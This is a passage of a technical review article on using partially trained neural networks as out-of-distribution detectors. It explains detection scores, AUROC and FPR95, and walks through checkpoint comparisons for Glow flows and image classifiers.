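# Partially trained neural networks as anomaly detectors: when intermediate checkpoints outperform fully trained models

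## How a network scores unfamiliar inputs, and what a checkpoint is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets by fitting the function to example data. The fit is only reliable for inputs like the examples. A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object will still give an X-ray one of its ten labels, often with high probability. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far OOD inputs clearly differ from it. OOD detection is the task of identifying OOD inputs. A detector computes an OOD score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

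Detectors usually run on the fully trained network. *Unleashing Mask* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *OOD Detection with immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) report that a copy saved partway through training can separate ID from OOD inputs better than the finished network. How much such a result means depends on what the researchers counted as a finished network, which score the detector used and how they measured success.

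### Training, checkpoints and convergence

Training repeats one small operation many thousands of times. The procedure feeds the network a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\nabla_\theta L$ for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which usually changes on a schedule during training. For a classifier, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label.

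An epoch is one pass through the training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 128 makes 391 updates. The number of updates per epoch depends on the size of the training set and the batches, so epoch counts from different papers are not directly comparable. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), which tests error detection for scientific models, 500 epochs came to about 8,000 updates. A CIFAR-10 run at the batch size above passes that number in its twenty-first epoch.

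A checkpoint is a copy of the network's parameters saved at one moment of training, and the final model is the last checkpoint of a run. The file often also holds information for resuming the run, though a detector needs only the network. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library, advises saving the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), because it changes as training proceeds, and suggests adding the epoch and the latest training loss.

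"Converged" and "fully trained" can mean different things. They can mean that the training loss has gone flat, though scikit-learn's *Early stopping of Stochastic Gradient Descent* warns that convergence is difficult to monitor because the loss need not fall at every update. They can mean that the loss on validation data, which the training procedure never uses for updates, has stopped improving. They can also mean that the training schedule has ended. Montazeran and Köthe, for example, trained their image models for 250 epochs and called the models from the last epoch fully trained.

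These states can occur far apart in a single run. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Zhu and colleagues had reached a small training loss by epoch 60. After that, its loss on test images kept falling while its OOD detection got worse. In ordinary overfitting, a network improves on its training examples but gets worse on new examples from the same source, so this was a different problem. The standard remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which Prechelt's *Early Stopping* describes as using validation data to detect when overfitting starts and halting training before convergence. Because loss on new images was still falling, such a rule would have let the run continue past its best point for detection.

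### Three tasks that share a name

Papers use "anomaly detection" to describe quite different problems. A classifier may have to flag new inputs that belong to none of its classes while still labelling the others correctly. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the data without needing labels, may train on clean examples and then flag new inputs that it reproduces badly or assigns low probability. In outlier detection, the task may be to find unmarked anomalies in the training set itself rather than in new inputs.

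*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tries to clarify the field's terminology, using examples from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In open-set recognition, which the paper treats as nearly the same problem as OOD detection with a classifier, the network trains on six digits and meets the other four at test time. In anomaly detection, one digit counts as normal and the other nine as anomalies. In outlier detection, the experimenter takes one digit and mixes in a small fraction of the rest. The paper notes that outlier detection differs from the other tasks because the method has access to every observation from the start. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), keeps it separate for the same reason.

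The same taxonomy also distinguishes semantic shift, where an input belongs to a new class, from covariate shift, where the class is known but the appearance has changed, as when a sketch replaces a photograph. Most OOD detection research concerns semantic shift, because people generally want a classifier to handle an input whose style has changed, not reject it.

Whether the training set contains anomalies matters a great deal for checkpoints. If the training set is clean, OOD inputs never enter the loss, so training can affect their scores only indirectly. In outlier detection, the anomalies are part of the training set, so every epoch also fits the network to them. After enough training, it may reproduce them as well as the normal data.

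### What the standard scores read

The table gives five common scores, with signs chosen so that a higher value means the input is more likely OOD. Many papers use the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction of the threshold. In the formulas, $f_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$, the raw output that the softmax function converts to a probability, $p_i(x) = e^{f_i(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. The feature vector $z(x)$ contains the activations of the penultimate layer. The mean feature vector of class $c$ is $\mu_c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all classes share.

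| Score | Formula | Part of the network it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $1 - \max_i p_i(x)$ | Class probabilities at the output |
| Energy | $-T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$ | Logits, before the softmax |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c \, (z(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x)-\mu_c)$ | Penultimate-layer features |
| Negative log-likelihood | $-\log p_\theta(x)$ | Probability density from a generative model |
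| Reconstruction error | $\lVert x - r(x) \rVert$ | The model's output $r(x)$, an attempted copy of the input |

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced maximum softmax probability as a baseline, and it still serves as one. Its weakness is that the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. In a network with two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10. Their energies differ, at −2.13 and −12.13 with the temperature $T$ set to 1.

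*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score to recover that lost information. In one example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to an image from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The images' energies were −11.19 and −7.11, far enough apart to distinguish the two.

The Mahalanobis score uses features from the layer before the output. It measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class mean, after allowing for the directions in which features normally vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compared it with maximum softmax probability on one CIFAR-10 network, with SVHN as the OOD data and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. The softmax baseline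 detected 32% of the SVHN images and the Mahalanobis score 55%. Adding the same measurement from earlier layers raised the figure to 91%. All three results came from the same parameters, so a finding that one checkpoint detects better than another may not hold under a different score.

A generative model's score for a new input is often its training loss on that input. This loss is negative log-likelihood for likelihood-based models and reconstruction error for autoencoders, which compress their input and rebuild it. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort detectors by whether the evidence comes from the outputs, the features or a generative model. Other detectors use gradients. The gradient-norm score, for example, measures how much a single training step on an input would change the parameters.

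### AUROC and FPR95

To compare detectors, researchers run them on ID and OOD test inputs and measure how well the scores separate the two groups, usually with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

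Suppose four ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD inputs at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than all four ID inputs, which gives eight correctly ordered pairs. The OOD input at 0.4 scores higher than three ID inputs but lower than the one at 0.6, which gives three more. Eleven of the twelve ID–OOD pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.917.

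Only the order of the scores matters, so a score can work even if its absolute values look absurd. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its top probability averaged 91%. The AUROC for separating noise from real digits was still 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher.

FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. The example has only four ID inputs, too few for an exact 95%, so we set the threshold at 0.6 to accept all of them. The OOD input at 0.4 falls below this threshold and is also accepted, so the rate is one in three.

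FPR95 depends heavily on the most unusual ID inputs, because they determine the threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs. The two metrics can therefore rank detectors in opposite orders. If the ID score of 0.6 rises to 0.95 and the other scores stay the same, nine of the twelve pairs remain correct, for an AUROC of 0.75, but a threshold that accepts every ID input also accepts every OOD input. If the ID score stays at 0.6 and the OOD score of 0.4 falls to 0.05 instead, the AUROC is only 0.67, but the detector misses just one of the three OOD inputs.

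FPR95 and AUROC can also rank detectors differently on real data. On a set of texture images, Liu and colleagues found that energy beat maximum softmax probability on FPR95 (52.8% against 59.3%) but lost to it on AUROC (0.852 against 0.885). *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, reports both the detector with the best AUROC and the one with the best FPR95, and advises against choosing a detector by AUROC alone.

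AUROC can also be fairly high when a detector performs poorly at a particular threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, on a CIFAR-10 network. With SVHN as the OOD data, ODIN's AUROC was 0.899, but the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 51% of SVHN images. They also note that detectors with equal AUROC can leave very different gaps between the two groups of scores. A perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold separates the groups. Two checkpoints of the same run may put their scores on different scales and so need different thresholds, which AUROC does not show.

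Definitions of FPR95 also vary. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers treat ID inputs as the positive class and others treat OOD inputs as positive. *MorphSNN* (2026) sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and reports the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. In the original seven scores, a threshold that catches all three OOD inputs wrongly flags one of the four ID inputs, so this version of FPR95 is one in four rather than one in three. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

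### Why the final model seemed the obvious choice

If a generative model's probability density is close to the true density of the training data, the model should assign low probability to inputs from a different distribution. Each further epoch of maximum-likelihood training should bring the model's density closer to the true one.

A similar argument applies to classifiers. Liu and colleagues show that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of ID inputs overall. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, base their argument on calibration, the match between a classifier's stated probabilities and how often it is right. A model that minimised cross-entropy on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated, so they reason that the low-probability predictions of a model with lower test error should be more trustworthy warnings. They also measured a correlation of 0.95 between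 accuracy and AUROC on standard benchmarks. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, call the belief that accuracy brings better detection "widely held", but dispute it with their own results.

When the training data is clean, these arguments share a flaw. The loss is computed only on ID inputs, so training lowers their scores but does not constrain the scores of other inputs. If those scores fall faster, the gap between the two groups shrinks even as the fit improves. Good calibration does not rule this out, because it describes only inputs from the training distribution.

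The expectation does sometimes hold. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* computed likelihoods with a diffusion model (a generative model that learns to remove noise) at five checkpoints from epoch 100 to epoch 500. The likelihoods tracked prediction error most clearly at epoch 500.

### Matching the final model, or beating it

Using an early checkpoint that matches the final model saves computation, and diminishing returns from training are enough to explain the match. In *Flow Mismatching* (2026), a detector of defects in industrial photographs improved quickly from epoch 100, then levelled off and showed no sustained decline up to epoch 2,000. Stopping on that plateau would have reduced accuracy little or not at all.

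An early checkpoint beating the final model is a stronger result, because it implies later updates reduced the separation between familiar and OOD inputs. The result is also harder to use, because someone has to pick the right checkpoint without seeing the OOD inputs it will score.

Montazeran and Köthe found that an early checkpoint can match, beat or trail a later one, even with a single type of generative model and the gradient-norm score. When the model was trained on ImageNet32, a set of shrunken photographs, and scored images five at a time, its AUROC was 1.0000 against all four OOD datasets at both epoch 10 and epoch 250. When it was trained on SVHN and scored single images, with ImageNet32 as the OOD data, AUROC fell from 0.983 at epoch 10 to 0.909 at the end. With those two datasets swapped, AUROC rose from 0.895 at epoch 40, when the score put about one in ten pairs of in-distribution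 and OOD images in the wrong order, to 0.999 at the end.

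## Generative image models tested at successive checkpoints

If a generative model is trained by maximum likelihood, the negative log-likelihood it assigns to an input can be used directly as an OOD score. That score can fail completely, even when the model is fully trained and the two datasets look easy to tell apart. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to the photographs.

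### House numbers with higher likelihoods than photographs

Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network $f_\theta$ that turns an image $x$ into a code of the same size, and training pushes the codes towards a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a Gaussian. Because the network is invertible, the density of an image has an exact formula:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_z(f_\theta(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial x} \right|$$

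The first term is the log-density of the code. The second corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses space around the image.

Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values. Lower means more likely. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods was shifted towards higher values, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. A model trained on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) likewise gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder (VAE), failed on the same pairs. The failure occurs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN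 did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tested likelihood as an out-of-distribution detector, with CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.16 under PixelCNN++ and between 0.04 and 0.09 under two VAEs. A multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels scored 0.02, meaning it gave the SVHN image the higher likelihood in 98% of pairs of one CIFAR-10 and one SVHN image. The failure therefore doesn't require deep layers or a long training run, since a Gaussian has neither.

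Stopping early would not have helped the 2018 model either. Nalisnick and colleagues tracked bits per dimension over the full training run of 100,000 updates with batches of 32, or about 64 epochs. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout, and the gap stayed roughly constant.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect this. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the mean image, which is nearly the same for the two datasets. They then considered a simplified Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image. The difference in average log-likelihood between SVHN and CIFAR-10 becomes

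$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian over codes, and each $\alpha_c$ is a number computed from the network's weights for one colour channel. The coefficients are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's. Every term is a square times a positive number, so the difference cannot be negative whatever the weights are. Within the limits of the approximation, no checkpoint of such a model can put the two datasets in the right order on average.

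### Typical images and probable images

One explanation is that a point can have high density without being typical of the distribution. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a high-dimensional Gaussian. Its density is highest at the mean, but in 3,072 dimensions with unit variance, almost every random draw lands in a thin shell about 55 units away, called the typical set, because the region near the mean has so little volume. An image at the mean would be an anomaly even though it would have a higher likelihood than almost any draw.

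Their remedy flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a single input the score is

$$S(x) = \left| -\log p_\theta(x) - \hat{H} \right|$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. It helps in the notorious case but costs something elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary likelihood test with a two-sided one under PixelCNN++, AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.16 to 0.69, while AUROC against CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, fell from 0.88 to 0.77.

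Images can also land in the typical set by accident. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) tested five flow architectures, traced this to image complexity, and concluded that flow likelihoods are untrustworthy for OOD detection. The problem remained open enough to motivate *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

### Deriving the gradient-norm score

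Montazeran and Köthe ran most of their checkpoint tests with a different score, taken from *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* by Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024). One argument for this score is that likelihood depends on how the data are encoded. When Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value coordinates, the pictures stayed the same but their bits per dimension shifted by 0.18 to 1.76. For comparison, the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the 2018 experiment was about 1.08 bits per dimension.

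Gradients avoid this. If $t = T(x)$ is the same image in new coordinates, then

$$\log p_\theta(t) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log \left| \det \frac{\partial T}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term does not contain $\theta$, so its gradient with respect to the parameters is zero. The gradient is therefore the same in both coordinate systems.

The score is based on the idea that a training step on a familiar image should barely change a converged model's parameters, because the model has little left to learn from it, while a step on an unfamiliar image should change them more. A classical way to measure the size of a gradient $g$ is $g^\top F^{-1} g$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average of $gg^\top$ over the model's samples. This measure gives less weight to parameters whose gradients are usually large. Dauncey and colleagues' Glow model had about 44 million parameters, so storing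 its Fisher matrix would have taken about 7,700 terabytes.

They therefore simplified. In the parts of the matrix that they could compute, entries on the diagonal were about five times as large as the others, so they treated each layer's block as a multiple of the identity matrix. The measure for layer $j$ then reduces to the squared length of that layer's gradient, and they work with its logarithm:

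$$s_j(x) = \log \left\lVert \nabla_{\theta_j} \log p_\theta(x) \right\rVert^2$$

Keeping the layers separate matters because their gradients differ in size by orders of magnitude, and a single overall length would reflect only the few largest. Theory suggests that $s_j$ should be roughly normally distributed for ID images, and the histograms agreed. The method computes $s_j$ for a set of ID images that the model did not train on, and records the mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each layer. The OOD score of a new image is the sum of the Gaussian negative log-likelihoods:

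$$S_\theta(x) = \sum_j \left[ \frac{(s_j(x)-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_j^2) \right]$$

The second term is the same for every image at a given checkpoint, so only the first affects the ranking. Suppose a layer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The layer adds 2 to the score of an image with either $s_j = 3$ or $s_j = 1$, so the score is high for unusually small gradients as well as unusually large ones.

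The original intuition for the score assumes a converged model, but the formula only requires in-distribution images to produce consistent gradients and out-of-distribution images to produce different ones. This makes it less surprising that the score can work early in training. The means and variances depend on the model's parameters, so each checkpoint needs its own fit.

The method scores several images together by adding their log-likelihoods before taking the gradient. This usually makes detection much easier, but it assumes all the images in a group come from the same source. A detector that receives mixed inputs one at a time can't group them this way.

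### The Glow experiment

Montazeran and Köthe trained Glow separately on nine image datasets. The five colour datasets, at 32 by 32 pixels, were SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, ImageNet32 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The four greyscale datasets, at 28 by 28 pixels, were MNIST, FashionMNIST, KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and Omniglot (characters from many alphabets). The colour models trained for 250 epochs, most of the greyscale models for 200, and the Omniglot model for 100.

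The researchers tested each model with its own dataset as ID and the other datasets of the same colour type as OOD. The candidate early checkpoints were epochs 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70, 80, 100 and 150. For each dataset, the researchers drew 1,000 test images at random and scored them individually and in batches of five.

"Early" means very different amounts of training depending on the dataset. ImageNet32 has about 1.28 million training images in its standard form, so with batches of 64, the model trained on it had received roughly 800,000 updates by epoch 40. The complete 250-epoch run on CIFAR-10 took about 195,000.

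The table gives the AUROC for single colour images. In each cell, the first number comes from the early checkpoint and the second from the final model. The early checkpoint's epoch is in brackets beside the training set.

| Training set (early epoch) | SVHN as OOD | CelebA as OOD | CIFAR-10 as OOD | GTSRB as OOD | ImageNet32 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (10) | – | 0.9852 → 0.9377 | 0.9765 → 0.9243 | 0.9561 → 0.9215 | 0.9833 → 0.9091 |
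| CelebA (50) | 0.9896 → 0.9876 | – | 0.9799 → 0.9797 | 0.9755 → 0.9753 | 0.9865 → 0.9790 |
| CIFAR-10 (100) | 0.8652 → 0.8185 | 0.5410 → 0.4142 | – | 0.7191 → 0.6798 | 0.5893 → 0.7001 |
| GTSRB (150) | 0.9583 → 0.9579 | 0.9249 → 0.9177 | 0.9079 → 0.9221 | – | 0.9509 → 0.9499 |
| ImageNet32 (40) | 0.8949 → 0.9994 | 0.9999 → 0.9998 | 0.9996 → 0.9996 | 0.9999 → 0.9998 | – |

The early checkpoint is ahead in 16 of the 20 pairs, level in one and behind in three. Only seven of the leads exceed 0.01, while all three deficits do. Those seven leads all come from the SVHN and CIFAR-10 training runs.

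The early checkpoints gain about 0.01 on average over all 20 pairs. Nearly all of that comes from the SVHN model, which lost 0.035 to 0.074 on every OOD dataset between epoch 10 and epoch 250. Over the other 16 pairs, the gains and losses cancel to an average difference of about 0.0001.

Stopping early can hurt detection about as much as it helps. The CIFAR-10 model's score against ImageNet32 rose from 0.589 at epoch 100 to 0.700 at the end of training, and the ImageNet32 model improved almost as much against SVHN. The largest gain from stopping early was against CelebA, where the CIFAR-10 model scored 0.541 at epoch 100 and 0.414, which is below chance, at the end. This gain has little practical value because the early checkpoint was barely better than chance.

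With batches of five, the early checkpoint was ahead in six colour pairs, level in 11 and behind in three. Most of the ties were at 1.0000, the maximum AUROC, so AUROC could not measure any further difference. Montazeran and Köthe found that the gap between the ID and OOD histograms kept widening for the ImageNet32 model after AUROC reached its maximum. The clearest change in this group favoured more training. The CIFAR-10 model's AUROC against ImageNet32 rose from 0.825 at epoch 50 to 0.948 at the end.

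The greyscale runs add little evidence. For single images, the early checkpoint scored higher in seven of 12 pairs and tied in the other five. The only lead above 0.01 was the KMNIST model's against FashionMNIST, where it scored 0.732 at epoch 30 and 0.674 at the end. The Omniglot model separated all three OOD datasets perfectly after both one epoch and 100.

Montazeran and Köthe also tested ordinary likelihood on one pair, with CIFAR-10 as the training data and GTSRB as the OOD data. AUROC fell from 0.631 at epoch 50 to 0.550 at the end of training, which they attribute to growing overlap between the two distributions. Early stopping improved detection on this pair, but only from near chance to weak. It would not have helped with CIFAR-10 against SVHN in the 2018 experiment, where likelihood ranked the two datasets in the wrong order throughout training.

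### Choosing a checkpoint after seeing the results

Montazeran and Köthe fixed the final epoch in advance, but the early one varied. For single images, it ranged from epoch 1 for Omniglot to epoch 150 for GTSRB, and it often changed for batches of five. They give no rule for choosing the early epoch and don't describe setting aside OOD images for the purpose. They probably chose it using the same test AUROCs that they report.

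The extreme form of this practice is to report the oracle checkpoint, the one that scores best on the test anomalies. Identifying it requires seeing those anomalies, so its AUROC is an upper limit on what early stopping could achieve. Each epoch in the table had to serve all four OOD datasets, so it is not a pure oracle checkpoint. The epoch reported for ImageNet32 has a lower average than the final model, 0.974 against 1.000. Still, choosing among ten candidates after seeing the results will tend to overstate how well the early checkpoints perform.

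Part of the best checkpoint's advantage is chance. With 1,000 normal and 1,000 anomalous images, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.005. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured AUROC would exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 0.008. For an AUROC near 0.7, the standard error is about 0.012 and the excess grows to 0.018. Real checkpoints from one run have correlated errors, which reduces the effect. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

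Nine of the early checkpoints' 16 leads are below 0.01, so chance and selection could explain all nine. Chance and selection cannot plausibly explain the SVHN model's decline, because even its smallest drop, 0.035 against GTSRB, is more than four times the standard error of the difference. The CIFAR-10 model's lead of 0.039 on GTSRB images is much less certain, because it is only two to three standard errors before any allowance for selection. The two large losses, on CIFAR-10 against ImageNet32 and ImageNet32 against SVHN, are also far too big to be sampling noise.

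These calculations account only for the random choice of test images. A second training run from a different starting point might reach its best epoch earlier or later, or might not decline at all. Montazeran and Köthe report no repeated runs and no error bars, so the SVHN result is one clear decline in one run. Its four OOD datasets are not independent confirmations, because they share the same model and ID images.

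A smaller worry is that the researchers fitted the Gaussians on the ID test split and drew the 1,000 ID test images from the same split, with no stated exclusion. Images that helped set the means and variances would look slightly more normal than they should. But CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so if the whole split went into the fit, each image had very little influence on its own score. The overlap would also affect both checkpoints, so it is unlikely to explain a large difference between them.

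Even with unlimited test data, the best epoch would depend on which anomalies the detector will meet. Someone who tuned the CIFAR-10 model on CelebA, GTSRB or SVHN images would prefer epoch 100 to the final model, and would then lose 0.11 AUROC on ImageNet32. A fairer test would choose the epoch using some OOD datasets and report results only on others, or would fix one epoch for all models beforehand.

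### The same score in another group's hands

There seems to be no published replication of the checkpoint comparison. But Dauncey and colleagues tested the gradient-norm score on Glow models for the same 20 colour pairs, which allows a rough check on the final models.

Dauncey and colleagues' SVHN model had an average single-image AUROC of 0.975 over the four OOD datasets. Montazeran and Köthe's SVHN model averaged 0.975 at epoch 10 and 0.923 at the end of training. Their early checkpoint therefore only matched the average that Dauncey and colleagues' model already had, and against ImageNet32 it scored lower, at 0.983 compared with 0.998.

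The two groups' results differ far more for the ImageNet32 models. Dauncey and colleagues report 0.438 against CIFAR-10 and 0.300 against CelebA, both worse than chance, while Montazeran and Köthe report 0.9996 and 0.9998 for their final model. Across all 20 pairs, the two groups' results differ by 0.10 on average, mostly because of ImageNet32, while the early and final checkpoints within Montazeran and Köthe's runs differ by only 0.03.

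Training length could be one reason. Dauncey and colleagues do not say how long they trained Glow, but they trained their diffusion models for only 10 epochs, so it is doubtful that earlier users of the score always worked with fully converged models. The formula could be another reason. Montazeran and Köthe define $\sigma_j$ as the variance and then square it, whereas Dauncey and colleagues divide by the variance itself. This may be a notation error, but code that followed the printed formula would weight the layers differently.

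Dauncey and colleagues also question whether some of these pairs make sense as tests. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 both contain photographs of everyday objects and animals, and they see no meaningful boundary between the two. If they are right, the CIFAR-10 model's improvement against ImageNet32 shows that longer training helped it tell two datasets apart, which is less useful than recognising unfamiliar content. The same doubt applies to the near-perfect scores obtained when the two datasets swap roles.

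Their results with a weak VAE suggest that more training, or at least a better model, improves detection. The VAE produced incoherent images, and its single-image AUROCs with the gradient score ranged only from 0.43 to 0.67. They concluded that detection depends mainly on how well the model captures its training data. But this compares different models, and a single model can get worse at detection while it gets better at generating images, as happened in the SVHN run.

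### A flow trained on classifier features

An earlier experiment is firmer evidence that the decline can happen. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained a Glow-type flow on the penultimate-layer features of a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier rather than on pixels. The classifier stayed fixed, so only the flow changed between checkpoints. The OOD score was ordinary negative log-likelihood.

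With SVHN as the OOD data, AUROC was 0.961 at epoch 0, apparently after one pass through the data. It rose briefly, then declined to 0.844 by epoch 999. This comparison uses the first and last epochs, so it does not depend on picking the best one.

Cook and colleagues also tracked the loss on three sets of images. As training proceeded, the flow assigned higher likelihoods to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN features, and the gap between them shrank. By epoch 999 it was also overfitting, with clearly higher likelihoods for its training data than for validation data. But AUROC had peaked long before validation loss began to rise. Early stopping on validation loss would therefore have ended training well after the best epoch for detection, as it would have for Zhu and colleagues' classifier. Montazeran and Köthe show no such loss curve for their SVHN model, so ordinary overfitting could still explain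 some of its decline in detection performance.

The feature model differs from flows on pixels largely because of its starting point. A pixel model can assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to in-distribution images at every stage of training, which leaves no good early checkpoint. The feature model initially assigned SVHN low density but gradually lost that advantage. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) identifies ways that training a flow on one set of images can raise the likelihood of all structured images, and reports better detection when flows work on high-level features.

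Cook and colleagues found that the best epoch varied with the OOD dataset, the flow and the classifier, so, unlike the pixel study, they trained every flow for a single epoch and reported those results. This rule can be used without seeing the anomalies, though the SVHN curve may have helped to suggest it.

The one-epoch flow had uneven results. With ImageNet as the training data and a ResNet-50 classifier, it scored 0.982 on texture images, against 0.904 for ReAct, the best competing method. It scored 0.818 on images of plants from iNaturalist, against ReAct's 0.964, and 0.725 on photographs of places, against 0.919. Cook and colleagues do not report how longer training would have changed these scores, so the weaker results may be due to the method rather than to training for only one epoch. In either case, a short run that works well for far OOD inputs may not work well for subtler ones.

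### Other generative models

Montazeran and Köthe tested only Glow and suggest testing other generative models next. Recent work on diffusion models has looked for better anomaly scores. *DUO* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.897 over 12 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, the strongest competing method. On a near-OOD benchmark, DUO reached 0.835 and EigenScore 0.794. These results are not directly comparable with those of the Glow study, which used different models and datasets. Still, the gain of 0.059 from changing the score is several times the average gain of 0.01 that Montazeran and Köthe obtained by changing the checkpoint.

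## Classifiers and language models tested at successive checkpoints

In Cook and colleagues' feature experiment, a flow trained on a fixed classifier's features got worse at detecting anomalies. A classifier can also get worse at this during its own training. Most of the evidence comes from one study of image classifiers and two of text models, all from 2022 or 2023. These results are dated, since the text models are small encoders that turn text into vectors for classification, whereas current language models generate text and are far larger.

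### An image classifier that peaks around epoch 60

Zhu and colleagues trained DenseNet-101, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, or about 19,600 updates with batches of 256. During training, they measured FPR95 with the energy score on three OOD datasets. FPR95 was best around epoch 60, after about 11,800 updates, and had worsened by epoch 100.

In every setting they tried, they found a middle stage of training that detected OOD images better than the final stage. The settings included a second architecture (the wide residual network WRN-40-4), a second training set (CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes) and four schedules for lowering the learning rate. The OOD images came from SVHN, textures, scenes and iNaturalist's pictures of living things. For models trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on iNaturalist, AUROC also peaked in the middle of training under all four schedules, so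 the pattern isn't limited to FPR95.

The size of the decline is harder to state because the paper plots the best checkpoints' values but gives numbers only for the final models. On CIFAR-10, the final FPR95 with the energy score, averaged over the OOD datasets, was 42.7% for DenseNet-101 and 58.5% for WRN-40-4. On CIFAR-100, the values were 78.5% and 81.4%, respectively.

Zhu and colleagues write that a better earlier stage "always exists". This is partly true by construction, since the best checkpoint of a run can't perform worse than the last one. Picking it after the fact also overstates its performance, as with the Glow models. The CIFAR-10 curves are better evidence because they come from several runs, but those runs varied a lot on some OOD data. With SVHN, the final FPR95 was 46.4% ± 7.3 points for DenseNet-101 and 72.8% ± 13.8 points for WRN-40-4, so a gap of a few points between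 two checkpoints of one run would mean little.

The decline seems to contradict Vaze and colleagues, who found that more accurate classifiers detect better. Zhu and colleagues answer that the earlier finding compares different models, while theirs compares stages of one model. Both findings can be true. DenseNet-101 was slightly more accurate than WRN-40-4 on CIFAR-10 (94.0% against 93.9%) and had the higher AUROC (0.921 against 0.877), but each network detected best before training ended. The distinction is sound, though two networks with nearly equal accuracy are little evidence about the general correlation.

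### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

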